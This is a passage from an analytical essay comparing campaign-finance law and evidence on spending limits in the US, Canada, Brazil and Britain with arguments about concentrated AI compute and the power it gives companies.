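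The decision did not change the coordination rules for outside groups. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, in the law firm Skadden's analysis *NRSC v. FEC*, expect candidates to use joint fundraising committees more. They doubt that super PACs will lose many donors, because gifts to national parties are still capped and companies still cannot make them. An AI company that wants to influence a federal election has much the same choices as before the ruling.

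### Maine's limit on gifts to super PACs

In November 2024 nearly 75% of Maine's voters approved a limit of $5,000 a year on what any person or organisation may give a PAC for independent expenditures in state and local races. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor whose nonprofit Equal Citizens helped start the initiative, expected a lawsuit and welcomed it. He hopes the case will lead the Supreme Court to reject *SpeechNow* without overturning *Citizens United*.

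Two Maine PACs sued, and in July 2025 a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine blocked the limit in *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider*. The judge accepted, for the sake of argument, that a gift to a super PAC can be one half of a corrupt bargain. But she read *Citizens United* as holding that independent spending carries too little danger of corruption to justify limiting it, even if the danger is not zero. She concluded that the danger from gifts to a super PAC must be smaller still, because the donor is one step further from the candidate than the super PAC is. Every appeals court to consider the question since *Citizens United* had reached the same result.

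Lessig (2026), in *If not now, when?*, argues that the risk of corruption from donations to super PACs depends on the contact between donor and candidate. *Citizens United* concerned the spender and the candidate, and the coordination rules that keep those two apart don't apply to donors. Suppose that a mine owner meets a candidate for governor, discusses a permit and then gives $1 million to the super PAC that supports her. The super PAC may not plan its advertisements with her, but the mine owner was free to talk to her about anything short of a bribe. Giving the money through a super PAC doesn't make a corrupt bargain less likely if the donor and the candidate can agree to it in person.

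This is a good answer to the judge's reasoning about distance, but Maine still needs to show that the danger is real. Its lawyers cited two criminal cases in which candidates and donors had allegedly used a super PAC in a corrupt deal. Campaign Legal Center, which filed a brief supporting the limit, says in *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al* that fifteen years of experience have supplied many more. Lessig also cites a New York Times calculation that billionaires' share of outside spending rose from 0.3% at the time of *Citizens United* to 19% in 2024. That figure shows unequal influence, which the Supreme Court says the government may not address.

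Defenders of Maine's limit also argued that it prevents the appearance of corruption, citing the size of the vote and a survey in which most people thought that gifts above $5,000 were likely to lead to corrupt deals. The judge replied that public suspicion had not saved the limits on spending in *Citizens United*, so it could not save a limit on gifts. The defenders also argued that the Constitution's framers would have recognised "dependence corruption", in which officials come to rely on funders instead of voters. A court that accepted this idea could uphold limits without any sign of bribery. The defenders admitted that the judge had no power to accept it, and raised it mainly so that they could argue it in a higher court.

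Opponents say the limit would silence groups as well as donors. Charles Miller, a lawyer for the two PACs, told the appeals court that independent expenditures let people join together and speak, according to NOTUS's *Maine Makes Its Legal Case for Kneecapping Super PACs*. Both PACs get much of their money in gifts above $5,000, so the limit would leave them much less to spend.

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on July 29, 2026. *Federal appeals court hears Maine test case on regulating super PACs* (Davis, 2026) reports that the judges took Maine's argument seriously. Judge Ojetta Rogeriee Thompson asked whether a million-dollar gift to a super PAC set up for a single candidate would not at least look corrupt. Miller told the court that super PACs have a right to receive and spend unlimited money, a phrase Kavanaugh had used in the party spending case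 a month earlier. Judge Seth Aframe agreed, but said the question was whether they may raise it from one person or must raise it from a thousand.

NOTUS reported that observers expected a ruling in November or December, but news outlets had reported none by early December 2026. If Maine wins, the decision will conflict with those of several other appeals courts, so the Supreme Court will very likely take the case. If Maine loses, it will have to petition the Court, which accepts few of the more than 8,000 petitions it receives in a typical year. Kavanaugh's phrase suggests that Maine would have difficulty persuading the Court, although nobody in the party spending case had asked it to decide whether super PACs may accept unlimited contributions.

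### Montana's attempt to change what a corporation is

Montana's voters chose a method that relies on corporate law and doesn't depend on showing corruption. Initiative 194, which passed on November 3, 2026 with 65% of the vote, makes it illegal for corporations to spend money to influence any election, according to Winger (2026), in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative That Prohibits Corporations from Spending*. A corporation exists because a state creates it and gives it certain powers, such as owning property and signing contracts. Supporters argue that a state may also withhold the power to spend money on politics. The company's owners and managers would keep their right to spend as individuals.

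Hawaii has passed a similar law, which opponents are also challenging in court. In Montana, opponents sued on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the vote, according to the Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). The plaintiffs include nonprofit corporations and the Montana Republican Party, which is not a corporation but says the initiative harms it because its candidates benefit from some corporations' independent spending. The plaintiffs claim that the initiative violates the freedoms of speech, assembly and the press.

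Their strongest precedent is *Citizens United*, in which the majority said that a state may not make companies give up free speech in exchange for the benefits of incorporation. Montana's supporters answer that a company cannot give up a power it never had. But by that reasoning, a state could presumably also withhold the power to criticise the governor, and it is hard to believe any court would allow this.

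Montana's earlier ban on corporate spending on candidates dated from 1912, when copper companies dominated the state's politics. Montana's supreme court upheld the ban after *Citizens United*, but the US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2012, in *American Tradition Partnership v. Bullock*, without hearing oral argument. The new initiative changes the powers of corporations instead of directly forbidding their speech, but the effect on a company that wants to buy an advertisement is the same.

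The initiative also exempts news corporations. Without this exemption, it might stop a newspaper company from endorsing a candidate. But the exemption requires the state to decide which companies count as news organisations, and it gives a company that owns a television station a right that a hardware chain lacks. Federal law had a similar exemption before *Citizens United*, and the majority in that case treated it as a reason to doubt the whole ban.

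### Canada accepts equality as a reason

The United Kingdom and Canada cap what candidates, parties and outside groups may spend on elections. Canada's Supreme Court considered the limits on outside groups in *Harper v. Canada* (2004). The law limited each group to C$3,000 of election advertising in any one district and C$150,000 nationwide, adjusted for inflation.

The Canadian court agreed that the limits restricted free expression, but upheld them by 6 to 3. It accepted that wealthy groups could otherwise dominate the debate, and that voters choose better when they can hear all sides. This is nearly the opposite of what the American court held in *Buckley*. The Canadian majority also required less evidence. Because the harm is difficult to measure, it accepted a reasonable fear that outside advertising would distort elections, without proof that it ever had.

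Canada's constitution makes this easier, because it expressly allows reasonable limits on rights that the government can justify in a free and democratic society. The First Amendment has no such clause. The three Canadian dissenters accepted fairness in elections as a legitimate goal, but thought the government had not shown a real danger. They also thought the limits were so low that ordinary citizens could hardly advertise nationally, while political parties could spend millions.

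## Is concentrated compute objectionable for the same reasons as political money?

Some objections to unequal political money also apply to concentrated compute. The one that applies best is the objection to unchecked power, because people may become subject to a company whose decisions they can't contest. Arguments about political equality, dependence on donors, and the separation of markets from politics apply in part. Bribery, the objection American courts take most seriously, hardly applies.

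Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen (2023), in *Wealth and Power*, distinguish two ways private wealth turns into power. In "wealth in the state", rich people and companies get the government to act for them, for example through donations and lobbying. In "power in the economy", they control other people directly, as an employer or a sole supplier can. Campaign finance law deals only with wealth in the state, while concentrated compute may lead to both kinds of power.

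### Bribery and access

A bribe buys an official decision, and AI developers don't make official decisions. A chip company that pays a developer to use its chips may be making an unfair deal, but it isn't corrupting a public office. A developer could bribe a public official, for instance by promising a legislator a well-paid job in exchange for a vote. That would be just as wrong if the developer owned few chips, though a richer developer can offer more.

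Access is a harder case. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, writing in The New York Review of Books (1996), thought that the largest corporate donors gave to both US parties to influence policy, or at least to make sure officials heard their side. By the end of June 1996, the tobacco company Philip Morris had given about $1.6 million to the Republicans and $350,000 to the Democrats, which Dworkin compared to a small insurance premium. A leading AI developer may get the same access without donating, because officials who write rules for AI need to talk to people who understand the newest systems, and many of those people work for a few companies.

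### Equal influence over common decisions

Dworkin objects to campaign money mainly on grounds of equality, but he first sets out a case for letting candidates spend as much as they like. On this argument, voters have a right to decide for themselves which messages to hear. Someone who sees one candidate's advertisements every night can still look up the other's views, and a government that limits the advertisements for fear that he will believe them treats him like a child. If poorer candidates can't make themselves known, the government can give them money or free television time.

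Dworkin replies that this argument treats citizens only as judges of an election, when they also take part in it as candidates, campaigners and supporters. Without money, they have little chance of getting anyone's attention. He thinks a vote every few years is not enough, and that democracy also owes every citizen a fair chance to be heard, though not to be believed.

A large AI developer could use the same defense as a rich candidate. Its customers chose its models and can leave, so limiting its compute would deprive them of something they want. Dworkin's reply is less persuasive here. Customers have no say in what a developer builds next, but car buyers have no say in engine design either, and few people think democracy requires giving them one. Dworkin's reply works only if decisions about AI are more like laws than like product designs.

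In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens should have equal resources for influencing decisions about the "collective properties" of society, which are roughly those that nobody can change for one person without changing them for almost everyone. Clean air is an example. Most uses of compute don't affect such properties. A company that trains a model to draft contracts, for instance, mainly affects its customers and their lawyers. But some decisions about AI do affect them, such as how much risk of a catastrophic accident to accept, or how quickly to release systems that could replace a large share of workers. On this reasoning, the public should have a say in those decisions, but nobody is entitled to an equal share of compute.

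The public can use its say over AI well only if someone outside the companies can examine what they build. Dworkin treats information as a basic condition of democracy, since people can't hold a government to account if it hides what they need to judge it. Private companies hold much of the information about frontier AI. A voter who wants to know whether a safety law is strict enough may have to rely on tests that the regulated companies ran themselves. Marciniak argues only that universities and public-interest groups need enough compute to test companies' claims without relying on those companies, not that researchers have a right to unlimited compute. A country could meet that need even if its compute were very unequally distributed.

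### Who depends on whom

Lessig (2013), in *On What Being a (Small r) Republican Means*, explains dependence corruption with an imaginary country called Lesterland. It has 311 million people, of whom 144,000, or about 0.05%, are named Lester. The Lesters hold their own election, and only candidates who do very well in it can run in the general election. Nobody takes a bribe, and the people still choose the winner, but every politician learns to keep the Lesters happy, and reforms that would anger them are very unlikely to pass.

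Lessig thinks the United States works in the same way, with campaign donors as the Lesters. In 2010 about 0.05% of Americans gave the maximum to a congressional candidate. He calls this corrupt because the Constitution's framers wanted the House of Representatives to depend on "the people alone". According to *Political Corruption and the Concept of Dependence in Republican Thought*, he has also compared the system to a compass whose needle still moves but no longer points north because its casing is magnetic. Tillman (2014), in *Why Professor Lessig's 'Dependence Corruption' is not a Founding-Era Concept*, disputes that this idea of corruption dates from the founding era. If Tillman is right, Lessig loses an argument he could make to judges who look to the framers, but voters could still object to a legislature that depends on donors.

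Lessig's argument assumes that an institution ought to depend on a particular group, as a legislature ought to depend on voters. A start-up that rents chips from Microsoft has no such duty, and depending on a supplier is a normal business risk. So small developers' dependence on large cloud companies isn't corruption in Lessig's sense.

Lessig's idea does fit universities and governments well when they depend on AI companies, even if nobody has donated anything. University researchers ought to follow the evidence, and Marciniak warns that cloud credits from a few companies may steer them towards topics that suit those companies' platforms. A regulator that can test a model only on its developer's computers depends on a company it is supposed to control, and so does a defence ministry that can't work without one company's model. But a government could reduce its dependence by buying its own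 compute or using several suppliers, without limiting what any company owns.

### When market success buys political power

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political theorist Michael Walzer argues that societies distribute different goods on different principles: medical care by need, honours by merit, and wealth by skill and luck in the market. He accepts that some people will own yachts and others not even a rowing boat, but he objects when success in one sphere brings control over another. He gives the example of George Pullman, a railway carriage maker who built a town around his factory and tried to own his workers' lives as he owned his machines. By this standard, Google's quarter of the world's compute is not unjust in itself, but using it to control politics would be.

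In a 1983 review in The New York Review of Books, Dworkin objected that people don't agree on the boundaries between spheres. Those who want to limit campaign spending say that money should not buy office, and their opponents say that limits violate rights to property and free speech. Walzer's theory can't settle the dispute, because it relies on a shared understanding that doesn't exist. People probably agree even less about compute, which is a commercial product, a scientific instrument and a military asset.

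Claassen and Herzog (2021), in *Making Power Explicit*, argue that many theories of justice assume governments can regulate the economy without economic power undermining them in turn. That requires a clear separation between politics and business, which doesn't always exist. Schneier and Sanders describe a case in Saline township, Michigan, where local officials voted to reject a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle were backing. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people, which settled and let the project go ahead. A limit on campaign contributions would not have helped the town, which may have had a weak legal case but was also poorly placed to pay for a long lawsuit.

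It is hard to measure how often wealthy people get their way in politics. Bennett and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who compared opinion polls on 1,779 policy questions with what Congress later did. When fewer than one in five high-income Americans supported a change, it happened about 18% of the time, and when four in five supported it, 45% of the time. The opinions of middle-income Americans had no statistically significant effect. The study doesn't show how the rich got their way, and other researchers have struggled to show that donations win elections or change legislators' votes. If donations are not the main way the rich influence policy, limiting donations won't reduce that influence much, and the case for limiting the wealth itself, or the compute that produces it, is stronger.

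Some governments have limited ownership for this reason. According to Bennett and colleagues, a tenth-century Byzantine emperor forbade poor peasants to sell their land to wealthy nobles. He said he was protecting the poor, but he probably wanted to keep land away from aristocrats who might challenge him. A government could likewise cap compute both to protect people with fewer resources and to protect its own power from private rivals.

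### Power without a check

In political philosophy, republicans (unrelated to the American party) think that people are unfree when someone else has unchecked power over them. Philip Pettit, who revived this tradition, calls its ideal non-domination. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. In *Private Government*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson similarly objects that bosses may give arbitrary orders, while workers can't vote them out and usually can't complain to a court.

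This argument fits AI better than the others do because it doesn't need a public official, an election or a donation. Cloud companies and AI developers can close an account, change how long they keep a customer's data, or forbid certain kinds of research in their terms of service. Marciniak calls this private governance. The danger is greatest when people need the service to take part in economic or social life, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions, and have no effective way to challenge those decisions.

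A company's size is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. A developer with a million chips and five good competitors may have less power over its customers than a small company has over a hospital that can't replace its software. But customers may have less choice than they think if several competing models run in the same company's data centres. The most direct remedies are a right to appeal and easier switching between providers. Limiting how many chips a company owns would help only if it gave customers a real alternative.

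Bennett and colleagues describe three views of power in a market. Libertarians see it only where someone uses force or fraud, so for them a company that rents out chips on harsh terms is not exercising power over its customers. Many economists see it in the ability to influence prices, which Nvidia probably has and a small cloud company doesn't. A more radical view treats all property as power, which makes unequal holdings objectionable in themselves. The republican view is closest to the economists', but it also counts control over what customers may do as power.

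The stakes of concentrated compute could become much higher. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes concentration of power among the risks of AI and counts a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the outcomes from which humanity might never recover. Such a regime is speculative, but if it came about, it would be too late to add a check. That is a reason to limit power before anyone abuses it, much as Congress capped large contributions without waiting for proof that each one was a bribe.

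### Where the comparison breaks down

Candidates compete for a fixed prize. If each candidate's chance of winning equals their share of total spending, a candidate who spends $2 million against an opponent's $1 million has a two in three chance. If both double their spending, the extra $3 million leaves their chances unchanged. Dworkin thinks that voters would lose little if campaigns repeated their advertisements less often.

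If two AI developers both double their compute, their market shares may stay the same, but their customers get better or cheaper models. A compute cap would therefore deprive customers of some benefits, a loss that a cap on campaign spending largely avoids. This is a serious problem for proposals to cap compute, but not for proposals that only require disclosure. However, some of the money spent on AI does go toward keeping up with rivals. Grey and Segerie warn that competition pushes companies to release systems before they have tested them enough, so a limit that slowed every competitor equally might make those systems safer.

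Every citizen has a right to an equal vote, so unequal influence over elections needs a justification. Richard Hasen, an election law scholar, goes further and wants "equality of inputs", in which each voter has roughly equal political power, according to New Rambler Review's *An Egalitarian Approach to Campaign Finance Reform*. Nobody has a comparable right to an equal share of compute. An equal share would also be useless on its own, because training a large model takes thousands of chips together, whereas a vote is still worth having when everyone has one. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which comes to one for every 400 people.

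The philosopher John Rawls thought that political rights must be equal in practice as well as in law, and that this takes priority over how a society distributes wealth. As Bennett and colleagues explain, he therefore preferred either liberal socialism or a democracy with widespread property ownership to a capitalist welfare state. His followers could oppose concentrated compute on the same grounds, but they would need to show that it damages political equality and that a simpler remedy, such as a limit on political money, would not be enough.

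A spending limit can cover one campaign in one place, but a data centre in Texas runs all year and may serve people in Kenya. This makes rules harder to write. It also gives Kenyans a stronger complaint than most Americans, who don't own the chips either but can vote for officials who regulate the data centre. Companies can also choose which country to build in. Marciniak points out that a few large electricity buyers may be able to shape a country's grid plans while remaining free to build elsewhere.

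The usual American argument for limits is weaker for AI developers because they don't hold public office. But this also means that voters can't remove the head of an AI company, however much that person's decisions affect them, as they can a senator who serves donors instead of the public.

### The case for concentration

Some projects need a great deal of compute in one place. If a hundred laboratories shared the world's supply equally, perhaps none could train the most advanced models. Safety research may also need concentrated compute, because researchers can't study how a very capable model fails until someone has built it, and large experiments are expensive. Marciniak accepts that large companies can speed up innovation and make sophisticated tools widely available.

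The cost of working on a smaller scale depends on how fast compute is growing. If a developer's compute quadruples every year, halving it sets the developer back six months. Cutting it to a tenth sets it back by

log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years.

This leaves out better algorithms, which could shorten the delay, and foreign competitors, which might not face the same limit. People who think AI is advancing too fast would welcome the delay, while those waiting for a new medicine might not. The need for scale also doesn't determine who should be in charge. Physicists need enormous particle accelerators, for example, and governments pay for them jointly and share them among thousands of researchers.

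A small number of developers may also be easier to oversee. A regulator with a hundred inspectors can send twenty to each of five companies, but only two to each of fifty. However, each of the five companies will have more money for lawyers and lobbyists, and their small number also makes them easier for a government to take over. A president who wanted to misuse AI would need only a few executives to cooperate. In campaign finance, hardly anyone would conclude that five donors should pay for every campaign because an election agency could watch them more easily than five million.

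The most worrying argument against dispersal is that it could spread dangerous capabilities. Grey and Segerie say that one motivated person with the help of AI could potentially do what once took a team of experts, and their examples of misuse include biological weapons and cyberattacks. More developers also means more places from which someone could steal a dangerous model. If each developer had an independent 2% chance of a theft each year, the chance of at least one theft would be

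1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10% with five developers, and
1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33% with twenty.

The 2% figure is only an illustration. Smaller developers might have weaker security, which would raise the risk, or less capable models, which would make a theft less harmful.

But sharing control of a model doesn't require giving everyone access to it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that communities manage compute, data and models together. The idea comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She distinguished between resources open to everyone, which users tend to ruin, and resources that a defined group manages under its own rules, which can last for centuries. Several universities, companies and public bodies could decide together what to train on a shared cluster and still restrict access to the finished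 model. Concentrated ownership doesn't guarantee that a model stays contained, since a single company can sell access to millions of people or publish the model. Garrido-Merchán admits that compute is a bottleneck for such groups, so they may have trouble building frontier models.

In *Equal Political Liberties*, Freiman objects to reducing people's means of capturing political power, on the grounds that this increases their motive to capture it. Companies would have a strong motive to capture an agency that decided who could have AI chips, because a single decision might be worth billions of dollars. A fixed limit for every company would give the agency fewer favours to hand out than case-by-case permits, but companies would still lobby over where to set the limit.

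## What did limits on campaign money achieve?

Spending limits have made elections more competitive in Brazil and Britain, the two countries with the most detailed evidence. Where the limit was lower, more candidates ran and incumbents did worse. There is much less evidence that limits change what governments do or make people trust government more.

### What donors get for their money

*Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (2003), by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, found little relationship between campaign contributions and legislators' votes after allowing for lasting differences between legislators and between districts. Only one in four of the earlier studies it reviewed supported the idea that contributions buy votes. If they did so cheaply, companies ought to give far more than they do, because governments award contracts, subsidies and tax breaks worth many times what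 campaigns cost. A company that could buy a $100 million subsidy for $1 million would keep giving until the bargain disappeared. Yet the paper reports that US campaign giving had not risen appreciably as a share of the economy in over a hundred years.

These results don't prove that money has no effect, because donors choose whom to support. If an interest group gives only to legislators who already agree with it, its donations will correlate with favourable votes even if they change nobody's mind. If the group instead gives to legislators whose support is uncertain and wins some of them over, its donations may seem to have no effect, because the legislators who needed no persuading still vote its way more often.

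Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem by running an experiment. CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, wanted Congress to pass a bill banning a chemical. It requested meetings with the offices of 191 representatives, all from one party, who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns agreed to attend. CREDO told a randomly chosen group of offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Because the choice was random, any large difference in how the offices responded probably came from that information.

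Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. But according to a press report quoted on Election Law Blog, only 2.4% of offices offered a meeting with the representative or chief of staff to visitors they thought were ordinary constituents. That would be fewer than five offices even if all 191 offices had been in this group, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

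Kalla and Broockman explain in a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network that the donors were not famous or especially rich. They suspect that big donors get a hearing even more easily, which is plausible, but their experiment tested neither this nor a contribution limit. If people who have given ordinary sums already get better access, lowering the maximum gift might not remove their advantage. A meeting is also only a chance to persuade, and the researchers did not show that the donors changed anyone's vote on the chemical.

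### Why the biggest spender usually wins

In Brazilian mayoral elections from 2004 to 2016, the candidate who raised the most money won between 60% and 67% of races, according to Peveri (2021), in *Interest Groups' Contributions and Political Selection*. This seems to show that money wins elections, but donors also like to back likely winners. Suppose that in each of 100 races between two candidates, one is more popular and has an 80% chance of winning, however much anyone spends. Donors can usually spot the favourite, who raises more money in 75 of the races. The better-funded candidate then wins

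75 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.2 = 65 races.

That is about the same as in Brazil, although money has no effect at all in this example.

The comparison can also make spending look less effective than it is. Suppose an incumbent who expects an easy race spends $1 million and gets 65% of the vote. At the next election she faces a strong opponent, spends $3 million and gets 52%. If the extra $2 million gained her four points, she would have lost without it. But someone who looked only at her spending and results would conclude that the extra money reduced her vote share by 13 points.

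Steven Levitt reduced both problems in a 1994 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*. He studied races for the US House of Representatives in which the same two candidates met more than once. Their personal appeal and the politics of the district were probably similar each time, so he could compare the change in spending with the change in the vote. He found that spending by either candidate had very little effect. His method can't rule out that a candidate became more popular between the two races and raised more money as a result.

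Money may matter more in Brazil. Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2017), in *Money and Politics*, estimate that 1% more spending raises a challenger's vote share by 0.74% and an incumbent's by 0.64%. A challenger with 30% of the vote who spent 10% more would get about 32%. By their estimate, one more vote costs the average challenger about $7 and the average incumbent about $8. These figures depend on a mathematical model of how candidates compete, so they are less certain than their direct comparisons between towns.

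### How Brazil and Britain tested spending limits

Places with strict limits often differ from places with loose ones in other ways, so researchers look for limits that vary almost by accident. Brazil provided a good example in 2015, after police uncovered a scheme that diverted public money into political campaigns. The Supreme Court banned donations from companies, and Congress capped what candidates for mayor could spend. Each town's cap was the higher of R$100,000 (about $30,000) and 70% of the most any candidate there had spent in 2012.

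Before adjustment for inflation, the two rules give the same cap when the biggest spender in 2012 spent R$142,857. But the law adjusted the two kinds of cap over different periods, which raised the flat cap by 8% and the 70% caps by 34%. A town where the biggest spender had spent R$142,000 therefore had a cap of about R$108,000, while a town where the figure was R$143,000 had a cap of about R$134,000. Avis and colleagues compared towns on either side of this jump, which had been similar in 2012 in almost every respect they checked, including the number of candidates.

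Britain has limited candidates' spending since 1883. Each constituency's limit is a lump sum plus an amount per voter. Limits were originally much higher in rural constituencies (counties) than in urban ones (boroughs) because rural campaigning cost more. Later reforms cut county limits by more than borough limits. *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?* (Fouirnaies, 2018) compares how elections changed in the two kinds of constituency, using records of more than 58,000 candidates from 1885 to 2010.

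This evidence is weaker than Brazil's because something else might have changed in the countryside at the same time. Members of Parliament justified the cuts by pointing to better rural transport, which could have affected elections directly. Fouirnaies gets similar results when he allows counties and boroughs to follow separate long-term trends, but this wouldn't account for a sudden change that coincided with a reform.

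Both studies measured what happens when the limit is higher. The British figures come from Fouirnaies's strictest test and use 2018 prices.

| Outcome | Brazil: cap about 25% higher | Britain: limit £100,000 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending per candidate | About 10% higher | £43,000 higher |
| Number of candidates | 0.26 fewer | 0.37 fewer |
| Candidates' background | Average assets 40% higher | Upper-class share 11 points higher, but not statistically significant |
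| Incumbents | Chance of re-election 11 points higher | Share of the vote 15 points higher |

The British effects look large because they are for a £100,000 increase in the limit, which is more than two and a half times the average limit of £38,000. If the effects are proportional, a £10,000 increase would lead to one fewer candidate for every 27 constituencies and raise incumbents' vote share by 1.5 percentage points.

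### Total spending

Limits reduce what each candidate spends, and they probably reduce the total. In Britain, total spending in a constituency fell by about 70 pence for every £1 cut from the limit. According to a column for CEPR, a network of economists, a general election in the nineteenth century cost up to 20,000 times the average adult's income, compared with about 500 times in recent years. The column lists spending limits as one of the main causes of the decline. Candidates used 75% of their limit on average from 1885 to 1911 but only a third in the recent period, so a small cut today would not affect most of them.

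The Brazilian evidence on total spending is less clear. In their 2017 draft, Avis and colleagues found no significant difference in total spending between towns with the higher and lower caps, perhaps because more candidates ran under the lower cap. But in a robustness check in the *Online Appendix for "Money and Politics"*, Avis, Ferraz and colleagues measured each town's distance from the threshold in reais instead of on a logarithmic scale, and found that towns with the higher cap spent between 9% and 16% more in total.

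American evidence comes mostly from the removal of limits. Independent spending rose after *Citizens United*, according to research cited in *The Impact of Citizens United* (2024), a study of television advertising in elections for governor. *Independent Spending in State Supreme Court Elections After Citizens United* finds that groups on the unions' side became much more active in judicial races, while those on the business side seem to have become less active.

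According to the Roosevelt Institute (2025), a progressive think tank, billionaires' election spending has grown 163-fold since the ruling, and over 80% of their spending in the 2024 cycle went through channels that were illegal before it. The ruling probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since billionaires have also become much richer, and some would have found other routes for their money without it.

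### Who runs for office

There is evidence that lower limits bring in more candidates. Avis and colleagues explain this with a model in which a candidate's chance of winning depends on their share of all the campaigning. When others spend heavily, a newcomer's first advertisement makes little difference, so running may not be worth the trouble.

A simplified version of their model shows how a cap changes this. Suppose that winning is worth R$300,000 to each candidate, that a candidate's chance of winning equals their share of total spending, and that two leading candidates spend R$100,000 each. A third person is considering whether to run, but she has few rich friends, and raising each R$1 costs her effort worth R$2. Her first R$1 would raise her chance of winning by 1/200,000, and so would be worth

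300,000 / 200,000 = R$1.50.

This is less than the R$2 it costs her, so she stays out. If a cap holds the leading candidates to R$60,000 each, her first R$1 is worth 300,000 / 120,000 = R$2.50, and she runs. She does best by spending about R$14,000, which gives her an 11% chance of winning.

In Brazil, the lower cap added about one candidate for every four towns, on an average of 2.9 candidates per town. The extra candidates were poorer and had other traits that usually go with losing, but they did win votes. Avis and colleagues found that the "effective number" of candidates, which gives little weight to anyone with few votes, also rose under the lower cap. In the appendix's alternative comparison, every estimate still shows more candidates under the lower cap, but the effect is smaller and only weakly significant at best.

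Fouirnaies found the same pattern in Britain, and Avis and colleagues cite a 2008 study of Canadian elections that linked higher limits to fewer candidates and lower turnout. Evidence from three countries makes this one of the better-supported benefits of spending limits. The evidence on candidates' wealth is good for Brazil but weak for Britain, where Fouirnaies had to rely on titles such as "earl" and "knight" to identify the upper class.

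Banning a source of money can have different effects from capping spending. Peveri studied the other half of Brazil's 2015 reform, the ban on company donations, by comparing towns where candidates had relied on companies to different degrees. The ban barely changed how many people ran, how wealthy they were, or how close the elections were. It may also have done some harm, because women who had relied on company money became 7% to 20% less likely to run again than men who had.

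### Incumbents' advantage

The studies of Brazil and Britain found that spending limits hurt incumbents. Opponents of limits often argue the reverse, that limits protect incumbents because challengers need to spend a lot to become known. Among Brazilian mayors who could run again, about 23% won re-election under the lower cap and 34% under the higher one. Incumbents found it easier to raise money, so they gained most from a higher cap. Under it they spent about R$10,300 more, while all their challengers together spent only about R$1,100 more, a difference that could be due to chance.

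A lower cap hurts incumbents by reducing their financial lead and by bringing in new opponents. In Avis and colleagues' model, cutting a cap from R$100,000 to R$50,000 would reduce the average incumbent's vote share by six percentage points, but by only three if no new candidates could enter. A limit might therefore have less effect in a country where two parties choose nearly all the serious candidates.

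In Britain, some of the incumbents' better results under high limits could reflect their quality as candidates rather than the advantage of holding a seat. Good candidates tend to win seats, and voters may recognise them more easily when campaigns spend more. To check this, Fouirnaies compared the same people before and after they held a seat. Incumbency added 2.5 points to their vote share on average, and this advantage grew by about two points for each extra £100,000 in the limit. Higher limits still helped incumbents in this test, but by much less than the 15 points in the table.

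Brazil's ban on company donations also hurt some incumbents. Among mayors who had depended moderately on companies, those without much education and those from big parties lost about 5% of their votes. Mayors who had depended on companies most were better at finding other money. The losses were concentrated in towns with low economic growth, high death rates or a lot of oil revenue, which tends to accompany corruption in Brazil. Peveri concludes that the ban mainly removed weak mayors who had needed money to hide a poor record.

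### Who wins

Apart from the effect on incumbents, limits seem to have had little influence on which kinds of people won in Brazil. Some evidence suggests that winners were wealthier under the higher cap, but their party, sex, age and education were about the same.

A limit can still favour one party when some parties have more money than others. *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (Fouirnaies, 2020), a later version of the British study, covers more than 70,000 candidates up to 2019 and finds that higher limits mainly put Labour candidates at a disadvantage. The 2018 draft suggests that this is because Labour candidates increased their spending less when limits rose. For each £1 increase in the limit, Conservative and Liberal candidates spent about 70 pence more, and Labour candidates about 30 pence more.

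In the United States, *Citizens United* struck down bans on corporate and union spending that only some states had. *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) links the ruling to an increase of about four percentage points in a Republican's chance of winning a state house race, and of ten points or more in several states. In a chamber with 100 contested seats, four points would mean about four more Republicans on average. The estimate assumes that the affected states would otherwise have moved in line with the rest, which is hard to be sure of because Republicans made large gains across the country in 2010.

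This finding casts doubt on the Supreme Court's distinction between giving and spending, which dates from *Buckley*. Harvey (2019) studied the ruling's effects on conservative members of the House and concludes that the distinction has little empirical foundation. However, a change in who wins is not evidence of bribery, the only harm the Court now accepts as a reason for limits.

Contribution limits can also affect how extreme the winners are. The political scientist Michael Barber compared states with different limits and explains in Good Authority's *Which kinds of campaign donations lead to more polarized legislatures?* that lower limits can make a legislature more moderate or more polarised, depending on whose money they restrict. Individual donors tend to prefer ideologically extreme candidates, while PACs that want access tend to support moderates. States with higher limits on individuals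 therefore elected more polarised legislators, and states with higher limits on PACs elected more moderate ones, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate donations are good for political moderation* (2021).

Limits on parties may have a similar drawback. LSE's *Campaign finance laws may be making political polarization worse* reports that legislatures are considerably less polarised in states that don't limit party money. If the absence of limits is the reason, the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on party spending could help moderate candidates a little. But those states may have had more moderate politics to begin with.

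### Policy

Many supporters of limits hope that politicians who need less money will govern better. *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the Brazilian study, looked for improvements in policy, including education and health, and found no significant ones in the short run. An effect may appear later, since new mayors may need more than a few years to improve a school system. The newcomers may also have been no better at governing than the people they replaced.

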